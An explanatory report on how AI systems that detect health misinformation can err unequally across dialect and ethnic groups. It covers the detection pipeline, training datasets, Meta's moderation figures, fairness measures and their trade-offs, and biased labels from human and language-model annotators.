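# Bias in AI systems that detect health misinformation, and its effects on minority groups

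## What does a health misinformation detector do, and what happens when it errs?

A health misinformation detector is a machine-learning system that flags or rates health claims as false or misleading. Social media platforms, fact-checkers and public health bodies use these systems because people post more health claims than human reviewers could read. Detectors mistakenly flag some accurate posts and miss some false ones. Researchers call a detector biased when its mistakes affect some groups more than others, so that people who write in a particular dialect or language, or who belong to a particular community, have more of their accurate posts flagged or see more false posts that the detector missed.

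Much of the measured evidence that error rates differ between groups comes from the detection of hate speech and toxic language. In *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) found no systematic study of the same problem in misinformation detection, and mapped where it could arise. Their map is conceptual, without new measurements, but it lays out the steps between a post and the system's verdict on it.

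### Why the label is hard to fix

Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, counts a health claim as misinformation if it is wrong, misleads people or lacks supporting evidence, and if it could discourage people from protecting their health or weaken their trust in institutions. The writer's intent does not matter. Cui and Lee (2020), who built one of the datasets used to train detectors, treat honest error and deliberate disinformation alike in *CoAID*, because software has almost no way to determine what a writer intended.

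Health misinformation is harder to detect than spam because the labels depend on medical evidence, which changes. An unwanted advertisement for watches is spam this year and next, and nearly everyone who receives it agrees. *Combating Health Misinformation in Social Media* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recounts that at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not explicitly claim that masks worked, because the science was uncertain. Misinformation campaigns later used that hesitation to present masks as a tool of political control. In Cui and Lee's list of the ten most common COVID-19 claims on Twitter in 2020, "COVID-19 is airborne" comes second, just above the claim that mosquitoes carry the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) denied airborne spread in spring 2020 and later accepted it. A detector trained on the WHO's earlier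 guidance would keep flagging a true statement until someone retrained it.

Platforms also change their rules even when the science has not changed. Meta dropped its COVID-19 misinformation rules worldwide in 2023 because the global emergency declaration had ended, according to TheWrap's *Meta Will Stop Removing COVID-19 Misinformation on Facebook, Instagram*.

Other claims are partly true. Nan describes posts that take a correct fact out of context or attach a misleading cause to it, so the true part hides the wrong conclusion. Acceptable and unacceptable posts can also share most of their vocabulary. Under its *Misinformation* policy, Meta removes the claim that the polio vaccine does nothing to stop people getting polio, but allows the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine doesn't stop people getting COVID-19, so they should still keep their distance and wear masks.

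Chen and colleagues see an advantage in detecting health misinformation because most of it, unlike political misinformation, can be checked against time-tested medical science. Such checks work for the claim that bleach is a COVID-19 remedy, but they help much less with a new disease, when the science is still unsettled.

### From post to verdict

In the permitted post, a user writes that the COVID-19 vaccine does not stop infection and that people should keep wearing masks. Neumann and colleagues divide a detection system's work into three stages, and a platform may automate all of them or only one.

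The system first scores the post's check-worthiness, meaning how much the claim deserves a fact-check, using the text and often metadata such as likes and reposts. This saves the time of human fact-checkers, who are scarce. In one design, annotators sorted sentences from political speeches into opinions, unimportant facts and check-worthy facts, and a classifier learned to reproduce their sorting. Developers have to decide what is worth checking, and they often choose whatever interests the general public. Under that definition, a rumour that circulates only in one immigrant community scores low, however dangerous it is. If the vaccine post scores low, the process ends there. Suppose it scores high, since vaccines interest many people.

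Next, the system retrieves evidence. It either searches the web, sometimes keeping only sources with a good credibility rating, or looks for a match among claims that fact-checkers have already reviewed. It returns a ranked list of documents, each with a relevance score. This step can go wrong for the vaccine post, because the closest match in the archive may be a fact-check of a different claim, that COVID-19 vaccines do nothing at all.

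In the last stage, the system predicts whether the claim is true. A common method estimates whether each document supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, then combines these estimates, weighting each by the credibility of its source. If the system is given the wrong fact-check, it can carry out this stage perfectly and still call the vaccine post false. Other designs skip retrieval and predict from the wording, the publisher and the pattern of likes and shares. Neumann and colleagues warn that imbalances compound from stage to stage, because each stage works only on the previous stage's output.

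### Classifiers, prompted models and thresholds

Two kinds of model detect health misinformation. One is a fine-tuned classifier, which starts as a general language model that has learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text. Developers then train it on posts that people have labelled as misinformation or not, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. For each new post, it returns a score from 0 to 1, such as 0.72.

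A prompted language model gets no such training for the task. The developer writes instructions in ordinary language and may add a few labelled examples. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) tested detectors on Portuguese WhatsApp messages about vaccines, labelled by experts. Its prompt assigns the model the role of health misinformation classifier, includes examples, and restricts the answer to 0 or 1. Some models prompted this way reached a macro-F1 near 0.74, about the same as the best classical models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are misinformation) with recall (the share of misinformation that the detector catches). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and a perfect score is 1.

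Figures were higher for Reddit posts about cancer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 21 language models on 390 posts labelled by humans, giving each model between zero and five examples. The two models selected, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, both had an F1 of about 0.89 and caught 98% of the misinformation. If that F1 refers to the misinformation class, precision would be about 0.82, meaning that nearly one in five flagged posts contained something else, such as a patient's question, a personal experience or sound information.

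A detector flags a post when its score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. A post that scores 0.72 is flagged at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Raising the threshold flags fewer accurate posts but misses more misinformation, and no threshold avoids both errors unless all misinformation scores higher than every accurate post. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a "tradeoff" that meant Meta would catch less bad material.

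Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and reported that it had since halved its mistakes in the United States. It had raised its thresholds for removal, but it had also switched off some faulty systems and added layers of review, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the higher thresholds alone. These figures cover all banned content, from bullying to terrorism, and health is a small part of that.

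A false positive is an accurate post that the detector flags, such as the vaccine-and-masks post if it were flagged as anti-vaccine propaganda. A false negative is misinformation that the detector fails to flag. Chen and colleagues mention a false rumour, spread among Hindu communities during the pandemic, that developers of the COVID-19 vaccines had used cow meat. Failing to flag that rumour would be a false negative, and it would leave the rumour visible to the readers with the most reason to be put off vaccination by it.

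### The datasets behind the detectors

CoAID, MM-COVID and PUBHEALTH, three of the main public health datasets, all date from 2020. *MM-COVID* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2020) presents a multilingual collection. Kotonya and Toni built PUBHEALTH for *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020) because most fact-checking research dealt only with politics.

| Dataset | Size | Language | Source of the labels |
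|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | 4,251 news articles and short claims, of which 232 fake; 926 social media posts | English | Fact-checking sites and lists of myths for fake items; trusted outlets such as WHO, CDC and WebMD for true ones |
| MM-COVID | 3,981 fake and 7,192 real items | English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, French, Italian | Fact-checkers, through the sites Snopes and Poynter; official health websites for extra real items |
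| PUBHEALTH | About 11,800 claims | English | Fact-check labels, with explanations by journalists |

CoAID later grew to 5,216 news items and 958 posts, by the count in *Health Misinformation in Social Networks* (2024).

The labels are less reliable than they appear. In CoAID, a news article counts as true because of the outlet that published it. Only about one item in eighteen is fake, so a detector that called every item true would be right more than 94% of the time. The social media posts, however, are mostly fake, with 650 fake and 42 true after duplicates are removed. A model trained on the whole collection could do well by learning to label polished articles true and ordinary people's posts false. Such a model would be more likely to mislabel accurate posts by people who write about health informally.

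MM-COVID is uneven in another way, with 2,168 fake items in English, 336 in Hindi and 109 in Italian. Poynter displays claims only in English translation, and Li and colleagues used the claim when the original post was no longer available, so some items labeled as other languages may be in English. Neither CoAID nor MM-COVID lists the dialect or ethnicity of the people who wrote the posts, so researchers would have to add that information before they could calculate error rates by dialect or ethnic group.

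### What follows a flag

Meta's response to health misinformation on its platforms depends on the claim and the country. Meta removes false claims about vaccines when health authorities conclude that the claims are likely to lead directly to vaccine refusals. These include claims that vaccines cause autism or sudden infant death, and that natural immunity is safer. Meta also removes dangerous "miracle cures" such as bleach and black salve, and, during a public health emergency, false claims that put people at risk of imminent harm.

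For other health misinformation outside the United States, Meta relies on independent fact-checkers, who rate widely shared posts. According to Neumann and colleagues, Facebook posts rated false have carried a warning and been distributed less. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), written for the European Union's code on disinformation, describes technology that finds identical and near-identical copies of whatever fact-checkers have rated. A single rating or a single incorrect match can therefore affect many posts.

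In the United States, Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in 2025 and introduced Community Notes, which lets users write notes that add context to posts. A note appears only if raters from both political sides agree on it. In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement and pointed out that notes often rely on fact-checks.

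So far, notes rarely appear on the claims that professionals choose to check. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X, whose system Meta copied. The posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine and about the health benefits of nicotine pouches. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as the old programme labelled, which may well be true because volunteers are correcting other claims. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that 1.4 million contributors have produced 50,000 published notes, or 0.036 each. If professional fact-checking in Spanish shrinks, detectors that search past fact-checks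 will also have less to find.

People review some of these decisions, and software now helps choose which posts they see. Meta said in 2025 that it was using large language models to remove posts from review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. If a model misses a violation at that point (a false negative), no reviewer sees the post. By March 2026, the company was starting to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

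### What Meta does not publish

Between July and December 2025, Facebook removed more than 3.4 million pieces of content in the European Economic Area for harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour or interference in voting. Meta gives only a combined total, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the content concerned health. Users appealed just over 3,000 removals, and Meta restored 2,081 items, roughly two in three. That share is a poor guide to the other removals, because users contested fewer than one in a thousand and people who appeal are not a random sample.

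Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. In March, Meta had given a more favorable figure, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be right because the first is based on removals and the second on all posts.

Neither number measures how much misinformation the detectors miss. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of content it has already acted on. This estimate is also a worldwide average across most of Meta's policies, so a detector could do well in one language and badly in another without changing it much. Meta has announced that it raised its thresholds, without giving their values.

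### Slant and prejudice

Some critics also call platforms biased because, they say, platforms flag conservatives more than others. A higher flag rate doesn't prove that a detector makes more mistakes about conservatives. Chen and colleagues cite research in which right-leaning Twitter users were noticeably more inclined to produce and consume COVID-19 misinformation, and a perfectly accurate detector would flag such a group more often. A detector's errors are unequal if it flags a larger share of one group's accurate posts than another's, or misses a larger share of its false ones. This could happen to conservatives too, but only a comparison of error rates would show it. Facebook reportedly responded to the complaint by relaxing its standards for some conservative sources. Neumann and colleagues argue that this harms conservative readers, who are then more likely to see misinformation.

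Prejudice among the people who write posts is a separate problem from bias in the detector. Chen and colleagues report that Islamophobia motivated most of the COVID-19 misinformation in India that targeted Muslims. A detector may catch such posts as reliably as any others. But if it misses them more often than false claims about other groups, its errors are also unequal, and it fails the people the posts are about.

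## How is unequal error measured?

To compare a detector's errors between groups, a researcher has to know whether the detector flagged each post, whether the post really is misinformation, and which group it belongs to. The first is easy to record, but the other two are often uncertain, and mistakes in them can shrink, exaggerate or even reverse a gap between groups. Researchers developed the standard measures of unequal error for decisions such as loans and bail, and they developed the methods of sorting posts by group for general Twitter data, so neither has been tested much on health misinformation.

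### One detector, two dialects

Most training data are written in Standard American English (SAE). Many Black Americans and some other people use African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety. In an invented example, a detector checks 100,000 health posts in SAE and 10,000 in AAE, and 5% of the posts in each group are misinformation. The detector wrongly flags 2% of the accurate SAE posts and 6% of the accurate AAE posts. It misses 20% of the SAE misinformation and 30% of the AAE misinformation.

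| Outcome | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, flagged (true positive, TP) | 4,000 | 350 |
| Misinformation, missed (false negative, FN) | 1,000 | 150 |
| Accurate, flagged (false positive, FP) | 1,900 | 570 |
| Accurate, left alone (true negative, TN) | 93,100 | 8,930 |

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96.7% here. As with CoAID, a detector that never flagged anything would do nearly as well, at 95%. Only one in eleven posts is in AAE, so the detector's poor performance on them barely affects overall accuracy. The measures that reveal the problem are each calculated from one part of the table.

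| Measure | Formula | Meaning | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of accurate posts that the detector flags | 2% | 6% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of misinformation that it misses | 20% | 30% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged posts that really are misinformation | 68% | 38% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all posts | Share of all posts that it flags | 5.9% | 9.2% |

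Precision for AAE is low despite the false positive rate of only 6%, because accurate posts outnumber misinformation by 19 to 1. At that ratio, 6% of the accurate posts is more than 70% of the misinformation. Of the 920 AAE posts that the detector flags, 570 are accurate. A platform that published a single precision figure for everyone, as Meta does, would report 64%.

The gap in false positives can also look large or small depending on how it is reported. It is four percentage points, or a threefold difference, but in absolute numbers the detector wrongly flags more SAE posts than AAE posts. Only rates allow a fair comparison between groups of different sizes, and even rates are unreliable when they are based on small counts.

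### What counts as equal treatment

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare several conditions that a fair system might have to meet. Demographic parity requires the same flag rate in every group:

P(flagged | AAE) = P(flagged | SAE)

Here P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The example fails this condition, with flag rates of 9.2% and 5.9%. Hardt and colleagues object that a system can meet the condition and still serve one group badly. If the detector flagged 590 AAE posts (5.9%) but only 200 of them were misinformation, it would satisfy demographic parity while missing 60% of the misinformation in AAE. A perfect detector can also fail demographic parity, as in the earlier example of right-leaning Twitter users.

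Equalised odds, the condition that Hardt and colleagues propose, compares like with like:

P(flagged | accurate, AAE) = P(flagged | accurate, SAE)

P(flagged | misinformation, AAE) = P(flagged | misinformation, SAE)

Equalized odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same for every group. An accurate post then has the same risk of being flagged whichever dialect it is written in. A perfect detector meets this standard, but so does one that flags nothing, so meeting it does not show that a detector works well.

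Equal opportunity keeps only one of these two equations, and which one is a matter of interpretation. Hardt and colleagues define it for people with the "advantaged" outcome. In lending, for example, everyone who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan. A flag, however, does not benefit the person who wrote the post. Neumann and colleagues apply the term to false negatives, so that misinformation has the same chance of being caught whichever group it concerns. Someone more worried about wrongful flags could just as reasonably treat an accurate post staying up as the advantaged outcome, which would make equal opportunity mean equal false positive rates. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024), in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, list that condition separately as predictive equality. Anyone who reports "equal opportunity" for a detector should therefore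 say which error they mean.

All these conditions use only the group, the true label and the verdict. Hardt and colleagues prove that such measures cannot distinguish between some systems that produce identical figures in different ways, even when people would judge those ways differently. A gap in error rates is evidence of a problem, but it does not identify the cause.

### Why the measures conflict

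Now suppose that developers repair the detector so that it has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 20% for both dialects, which satisfies equalised odds. Suppose also that misinformation still makes up 5% of the SAE posts but 10% of the AAE posts, perhaps because a campaign has targeted AAE speakers. The detector catches 800 of the 1,000 false AAE posts and wrongly flags 180 of the 9,000 accurate ones. Its precision is 82% for AAE and 68% for SAE, and it flags 9.8% of AAE posts and 5.9% of SAE posts. Both differences arise because misinformation is more common in the AAE posts, since the detector's error rates are the same for both dialects.

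Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group's posts that really are misinformation. Out of N posts, the detector correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also, by definition, (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the FPR gives:

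FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the detector never flags an accurate post. In the example, developers could lower the AAE precision to the SAE figure of 68%. If they kept the FNR at 20%, the FPR for AAE would have to rise to 4.2%, more than double the SAE rate. If they kept the FPR at 2% instead, the detector would have to miss 62% of the misinformation in AAE.

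Chouldechova set out to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, meaning that they had similar precision. Both claims were correct, because the groups had different base rates. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ this much, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal error rates.

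*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) reached a similar result for scores before any threshold is applied. The first condition is calibration within each group, so that 70% of the posts scoring 0.7, for example, are misinformation. The other two are that accurate posts have the same average score in both groups, and that posts containing misinformation do too. All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

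The result does not justify every gap between groups. In the original example, both groups had a base rate of 5%, so equal FPR, FNR and precision were mathematically possible. The detector performed worse on AAE. A company that attributes a gap to the trade-off should show that the groups' base rates differ enough to explain it.

### Matching the measure to the harm

For people who write posts, the natural measure is the false positive rate, which gives the risk that an accurate post is flagged. For readers and the people false claims are about, it is mainly the false negative rate. Neumann and colleagues point out that the groups to compare also depend on the harm. The rumour that COVID-19 vaccines contained cow meat belongs in the false negative rate for Hindu readers, whoever wrote it, while a false claim about Muslims belongs in the rate for posts about Muslims. A researcher who sorts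 posts only by the writer's dialect would miss both problems. False positives also affect readers if the platform removes accurate posts they would have wanted to see.

Precision matters most to whoever has to act on a flag. A moderator who knew that 68% of SAE flags and 38% of AAE flags were correct would have good reason to trust AAE flags less, and might well do so without telling anyone. Demographic parity doesn't closely match any of these harms. A platform can compute it without finding out which posts are true, which makes it an easy way to spot a possible problem but weak evidence of unequal error.

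The error rate also depends on which stage of the system is measured. If the check-worthiness step discarded 20% of the false AAE posts, a 30% FNR at the verdict stage would apply only to the remainder, and the whole system would miss 44%. To evaluate the search for evidence, Neumann and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the relevant material the system retrieves for each community's claims, and how much of what it retrieves is relevant.

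### Errors in the labels

All of these rates except the flag rate depend on correct judgments about which posts are misinformation. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) found, using the COMPAS data, that if the recorded outcomes are biased against one group, the true gap in FPR, FNR or precision can have the opposite sign to the measured one.

The original example can reproduce this effect. Suppose human annotators had also mislabelled as misinformation 400 of the 570 accurate AAE posts that the detector wrongly flagged. Those 400 would then count as correct detections. The measured FPR for AAE would fall from 6% to 1.9% and the FNR from 30% to 17%, while precision would rise from 38% to 82%. The detector would appear to treat AAE better than SAE on all three measures, although its verdicts had not changed. An audit that uses the same kind of labels as the training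 data can therefore miss the bias it is meant to detect.

### Sorting posts by group

Datasets such as CoAID leave out the writer's race, so researchers usually have to infer it. In *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, Golder, Stevens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 67 studies that did this, for an audience of health researchers. Only 45 of the studies measured performance. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 93% and was significantly lower for people of colour.

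Self-report is the most trustworthy way to learn users' race. Researchers can ask survey respondents for their Twitter handles, as the British Social Attitudes Survey did in 2015, or search for users who state their race in a profile or post. But self-reports are scarce. In one sample of 14 million users, a precise search for such statements matched roughly 0.1%. People who state their race online may also write differently from those who don't.

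Names are easier to collect but much less reliable. One study in the review correctly identified 94% of White users by name but only 33% of Black users. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cites a study by Lockhart and colleagues that compared name-based predictions of race and gender with the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 people. Error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, and reached 100% for some subgroups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites 2023 findings that errors about race were most common for Black and Filipino scholars. Marriage can also cause errors. According to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), surnames predict race less accurately for Asian and Hispanic women than for Asian and Hispanic men, and some of these women share the surname of a partner of another race.

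Language models still make many mistakes when they infer race or ethnicity from names. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models that saw only the names on 263 X profiles got race or ethnicity right 69% of the time, and they often confused Hispanic and White users. Many names on social media are also invented. Profile photographs are unreliable too. Golder and colleagues cite a test in which only 30.8% of Twitter profiles had a single detectable face, and about a fifth of those faces were clearly someone else's, such as a celebrity's.

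Census data can link a user's location to race, though more loosely. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used this link to build a model that identifies dialect. They collected 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial make-up of the census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and then averaged the figures across each user's tweets. They call the result a "rough proxy" for the author's likely demographics.

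The model then learned which words were associated with each of four categories: African American, White, Hispanic and Asian. It assumed that a user's vocabulary roughly followed the make-up of their neighbourhood, but allowed each message to differ. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could therefore count as non-AAE if its words were more closely associated with another category. Blodgett and colleagues built their AAE collection from users with at least an 80% probability of using words associated with African American neighbourhoods, and less than 5% for the Hispanic and Asian categories combined, which left 830,000 tweets.

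Linguistic checks suggest that the model picked up a dialect. Of 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the African American category as elsewhere. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in the AAE collection as in the White one. The Asian category failed because it filled up with Spanish and other foreign words. None of these checks tested whether the model was right about any individual's race.

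### Dialect, race and the measured gap

Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak AAE, and not all AAE speakers are African American. Many people also switch between varieties. The false positive rate for AAE posts is therefore not the rate for Black users. If Black users wrote 30% of their accurate posts in AAE and the rest in SAE, and the detector reacted only to dialect, it would wrongly flag 3.2% of their accurate posts, compared with 6% of the AAE posts. If it also reacted to topics or place names, the figure for Black users could be higher, and a study of dialect alone would miss this.

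Sorting mistakes distort the gap further. The simple case is one in which the misplaced posts are otherwise typical of the group they really belong to. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved a result that amounts to this:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

For false positives, a is the share of accurate posts sorted into AAE that are really SAE, and b is the share sorted into SAE that are really AAE. With a at 20% and b at 2%, the true gap of 4 points would appear as 3.1 points. Random sorting errors like these always make a detector look fairer than it is, but a researcher who can estimate a and b can correct for them.

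Mistakes in guessing people's group are often not random, however. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. If 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group live in the rich neighbourhood, the true gap in approvals is 40 points. An auditor who guesses people's group from their neighbourhood would measure a gap of 100 points, because the neighbourhood also decides who gets a loan.

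A dialect model could easily create the same problem, since both it and the detector classify posts by their wording. Suppose half of the accurate AAE posts use many AAE features and are wrongly flagged 10% of the time, while the other half use few and are wrongly flagged 2% of the time, the same rate as SAE posts. The true FPR for AAE is 6%. If the dialect model labels only the first half as AAE and the rest as SAE, the measured FPR is 10% and the gap doubles from 4 points to 8. An 80% cut-off tends to select posts with many AAE features, so gaps measured this way may well be too large for AAE as a whole.

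Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied the effect of the cut-off in about 17 million mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' self-reported race. Guessing race from location exaggerated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and higher cut-offs exaggerated them more. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants left out of the comparison from 6.5% to 63%. Analysts can avoid a cut-off by counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, but in the same data that method understated the gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that this estimate stays biased however much data an analyst collects, if decisions depend on race among people to whom the model assigns the same probabilities.

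Researchers can avoid guessing anyone's group by writing the same health claim in both dialects and comparing the detector's verdicts. This test is close to counterfactual fairness, a measure listed by Kheya and colleagues, under which a prediction should stay the same if only the protected attribute were different. Because both versions make the same claim, the base rates are equal and any change in verdict must come from the wording. The test's value depends heavily on whether the rewritten post is something an AAE speaker would actually write. Even well-written pairs measure only how likely a verdict is to change, so a platform would still need real posts to find out how many of its users it wrongly flags.

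## Why would a detector make more mistakes about some communities?

Every step in building and running a detector, from collecting training posts to finding evidence about a claim, can work less well for one community than for another. Researchers have measured this difference in the early steps mostly on general Twitter posts and toxic language, so the case that it also occurs with health misinformation relies largely on analogy and argument.

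### Posts that never reach the training data

Developers who want English posts often run a language identifier, a program that predicts which language a text is in, and discard posts it doesn't label as English. Blodgett and colleagues tested two identifiers on the tweets that their dialect model had sorted. The open-source tool langid.py classed 13.2% of tweets in the AAE collection as not English, compared with 7.6% in the White one. For Twitter's identifier, the figures were 8.4% and 5.9%, or 24.4% and 17.6% including tweets with no assigned language. Nearly all of these tweets were English. Of 300 that the researchers checked by hand, only three were clearly in another language.

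Such tools compare short sequences of letters with reference texts such as Wikipedia, and spellings like "talmbout" for "talking about" match poorly. A very large dictionary lacked 79% of the words most strongly associated with AAE, compared with 58% of the most strongly White-associated words.

The filter barely changes the size of the AAE sample. In the earlier example of 100,000 SAE posts and 10,000 AAE posts, the AAE share would fall only from 9.1% to 8.6%. The bigger problem is that the filter mostly removes the AAE posts that differ most from SAE, so a detector trained on the rest has the fewest examples of them. Among 2014 tweets, langid.py failed to recognise as English about 20% of those with the strongest AAE wording, compared with 3% of those with the strongest White-associated wording. Blodgett and colleagues cut the loss to 0.5% by combining langid.py with their dialect model.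 Both identifiers are more than ten years old, and newer ones may do better.

Keyword searches also miss posts that use other names for an illness. In *AI and Misinformation on Social Media* (2024), Sepulvado and Burke-Garcia of the research organisation NORC write that researchers often collect posts by keyword and need to check that the results are representative. Some Americans call diabetes "sugar", so a search for "diabetes" and "insulin" would miss a post claiming that okra water cures sugar. Adding "sugar" to the search would bring in so many recipes that the post would be hard to find. Sepulvado and Burke-Garcia also warn that some people are more likely than others to delete their posts, and that collecting only text leaves out images and videos. They don't estimate how much any of this matters. But minority dialects can be scarce in health data. AAE made up only 2% to 5% of the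 examples in each class in the two datasets used in *The risk of racial bias while tracking influenza-related content on social media* (2021).

### Annotators who misread a dialect

The best-known evidence on labels comes from two 2019 studies of toxic language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. In both, tweets with more African American English (AAE) wording were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones.

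That classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both results can hold only if at least seven in eight of the AAE test tweets were labeled offensive. A classifier could then be right most of the time by calling AAE tweets offensive.

These rates are accurate only if the crowdworkers' labels are correct, so Sap and colleagues also tested the labels. They gave 1,351 tweets to new workers, telling some of them the likely dialect and asking others to consider the writer's likely race. Workers given neither prompt said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, many of the "offensive" labels depended on whether workers knew the dialect.

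Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. When they ran the classifiers on tweets from Blodgett's collection, a larger share of the AAE tweets was flagged in nine of eleven negative categories. One classifier marked 17.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the White-aligned tweets. These are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody had checked which tweets deserved a flag.

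The way the tweets were collected may also explain some of the errors. Most of the five datasets began with searches for slurs and other hateful terms, some of which are common in friendly AAE conversation. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same one of these terms, the gap usually shrank but did not vanish. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the datasets, yet the classifier trained on it still marked AAE tweets as sexist twice as often, so better annotators may not be able to make up for a skewed collection.

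### Labels written by language models

Developers now often use language models to label data, and these models' labels also vary with dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models pairs of short texts with the same content, one in SAE and one in AAE. On 20 pairs of messages, 18 models labelled the AAE version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labelled the AAE version angry more often. On 15 pairs of personal introductions, the models were 69 percentage points less likely to label the AAE writer educated. Törnberg produced the AAE texts by applying a list of dialect features, so they may contain more of those features than ordinary posts do. The models tested, up to GPT-5, are no longer the newest.

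In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate for AAE tweets. Telling the language models about the dialect made them assign AAE tweets to the negative categories more often, whereas it had made Sap's human annotators do so less often.

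However, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found no substantial disagreement along demographic lines between model and human labels on four datasets. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the item mattered far more. This is compatible with Törnberg, who tested whether a label changes when only the dialect does. If annotators of every background judge AAE harshly, a model's labels can match all of theirs equally well and still be biased against it.

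Labels can also be unstable in other languages. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reports that slightly rewording a prompt changed models' labels for Bangla hate speech, and that larger models were not consistently more reliable.

### From "offensive" to "false"

All of these studies concern tone, so applying them to health misinformation is an inference. AAE includes words that outsiders find offensive, which directly affects a toxicity label. But whether a vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on tone, and an annotator can look it up. Neumann and colleagues cite research, mainly on American politics, in which the average verdict of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople closely tracked that of professional fact-checkers. They also noted in 2022 that researchers had not yet studied how biased labels affect the predictions of misinformation detectors.

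An annotator has to understand a claim before checking it. In African American English, as in many languages, two negatives in a sentence reinforce each other, so the invented post "That vaccine don't give nobody autism" means that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, which is accurate. A hurried annotator who reads the negatives as canceling out would label the post as anti-vaccine misinformation.

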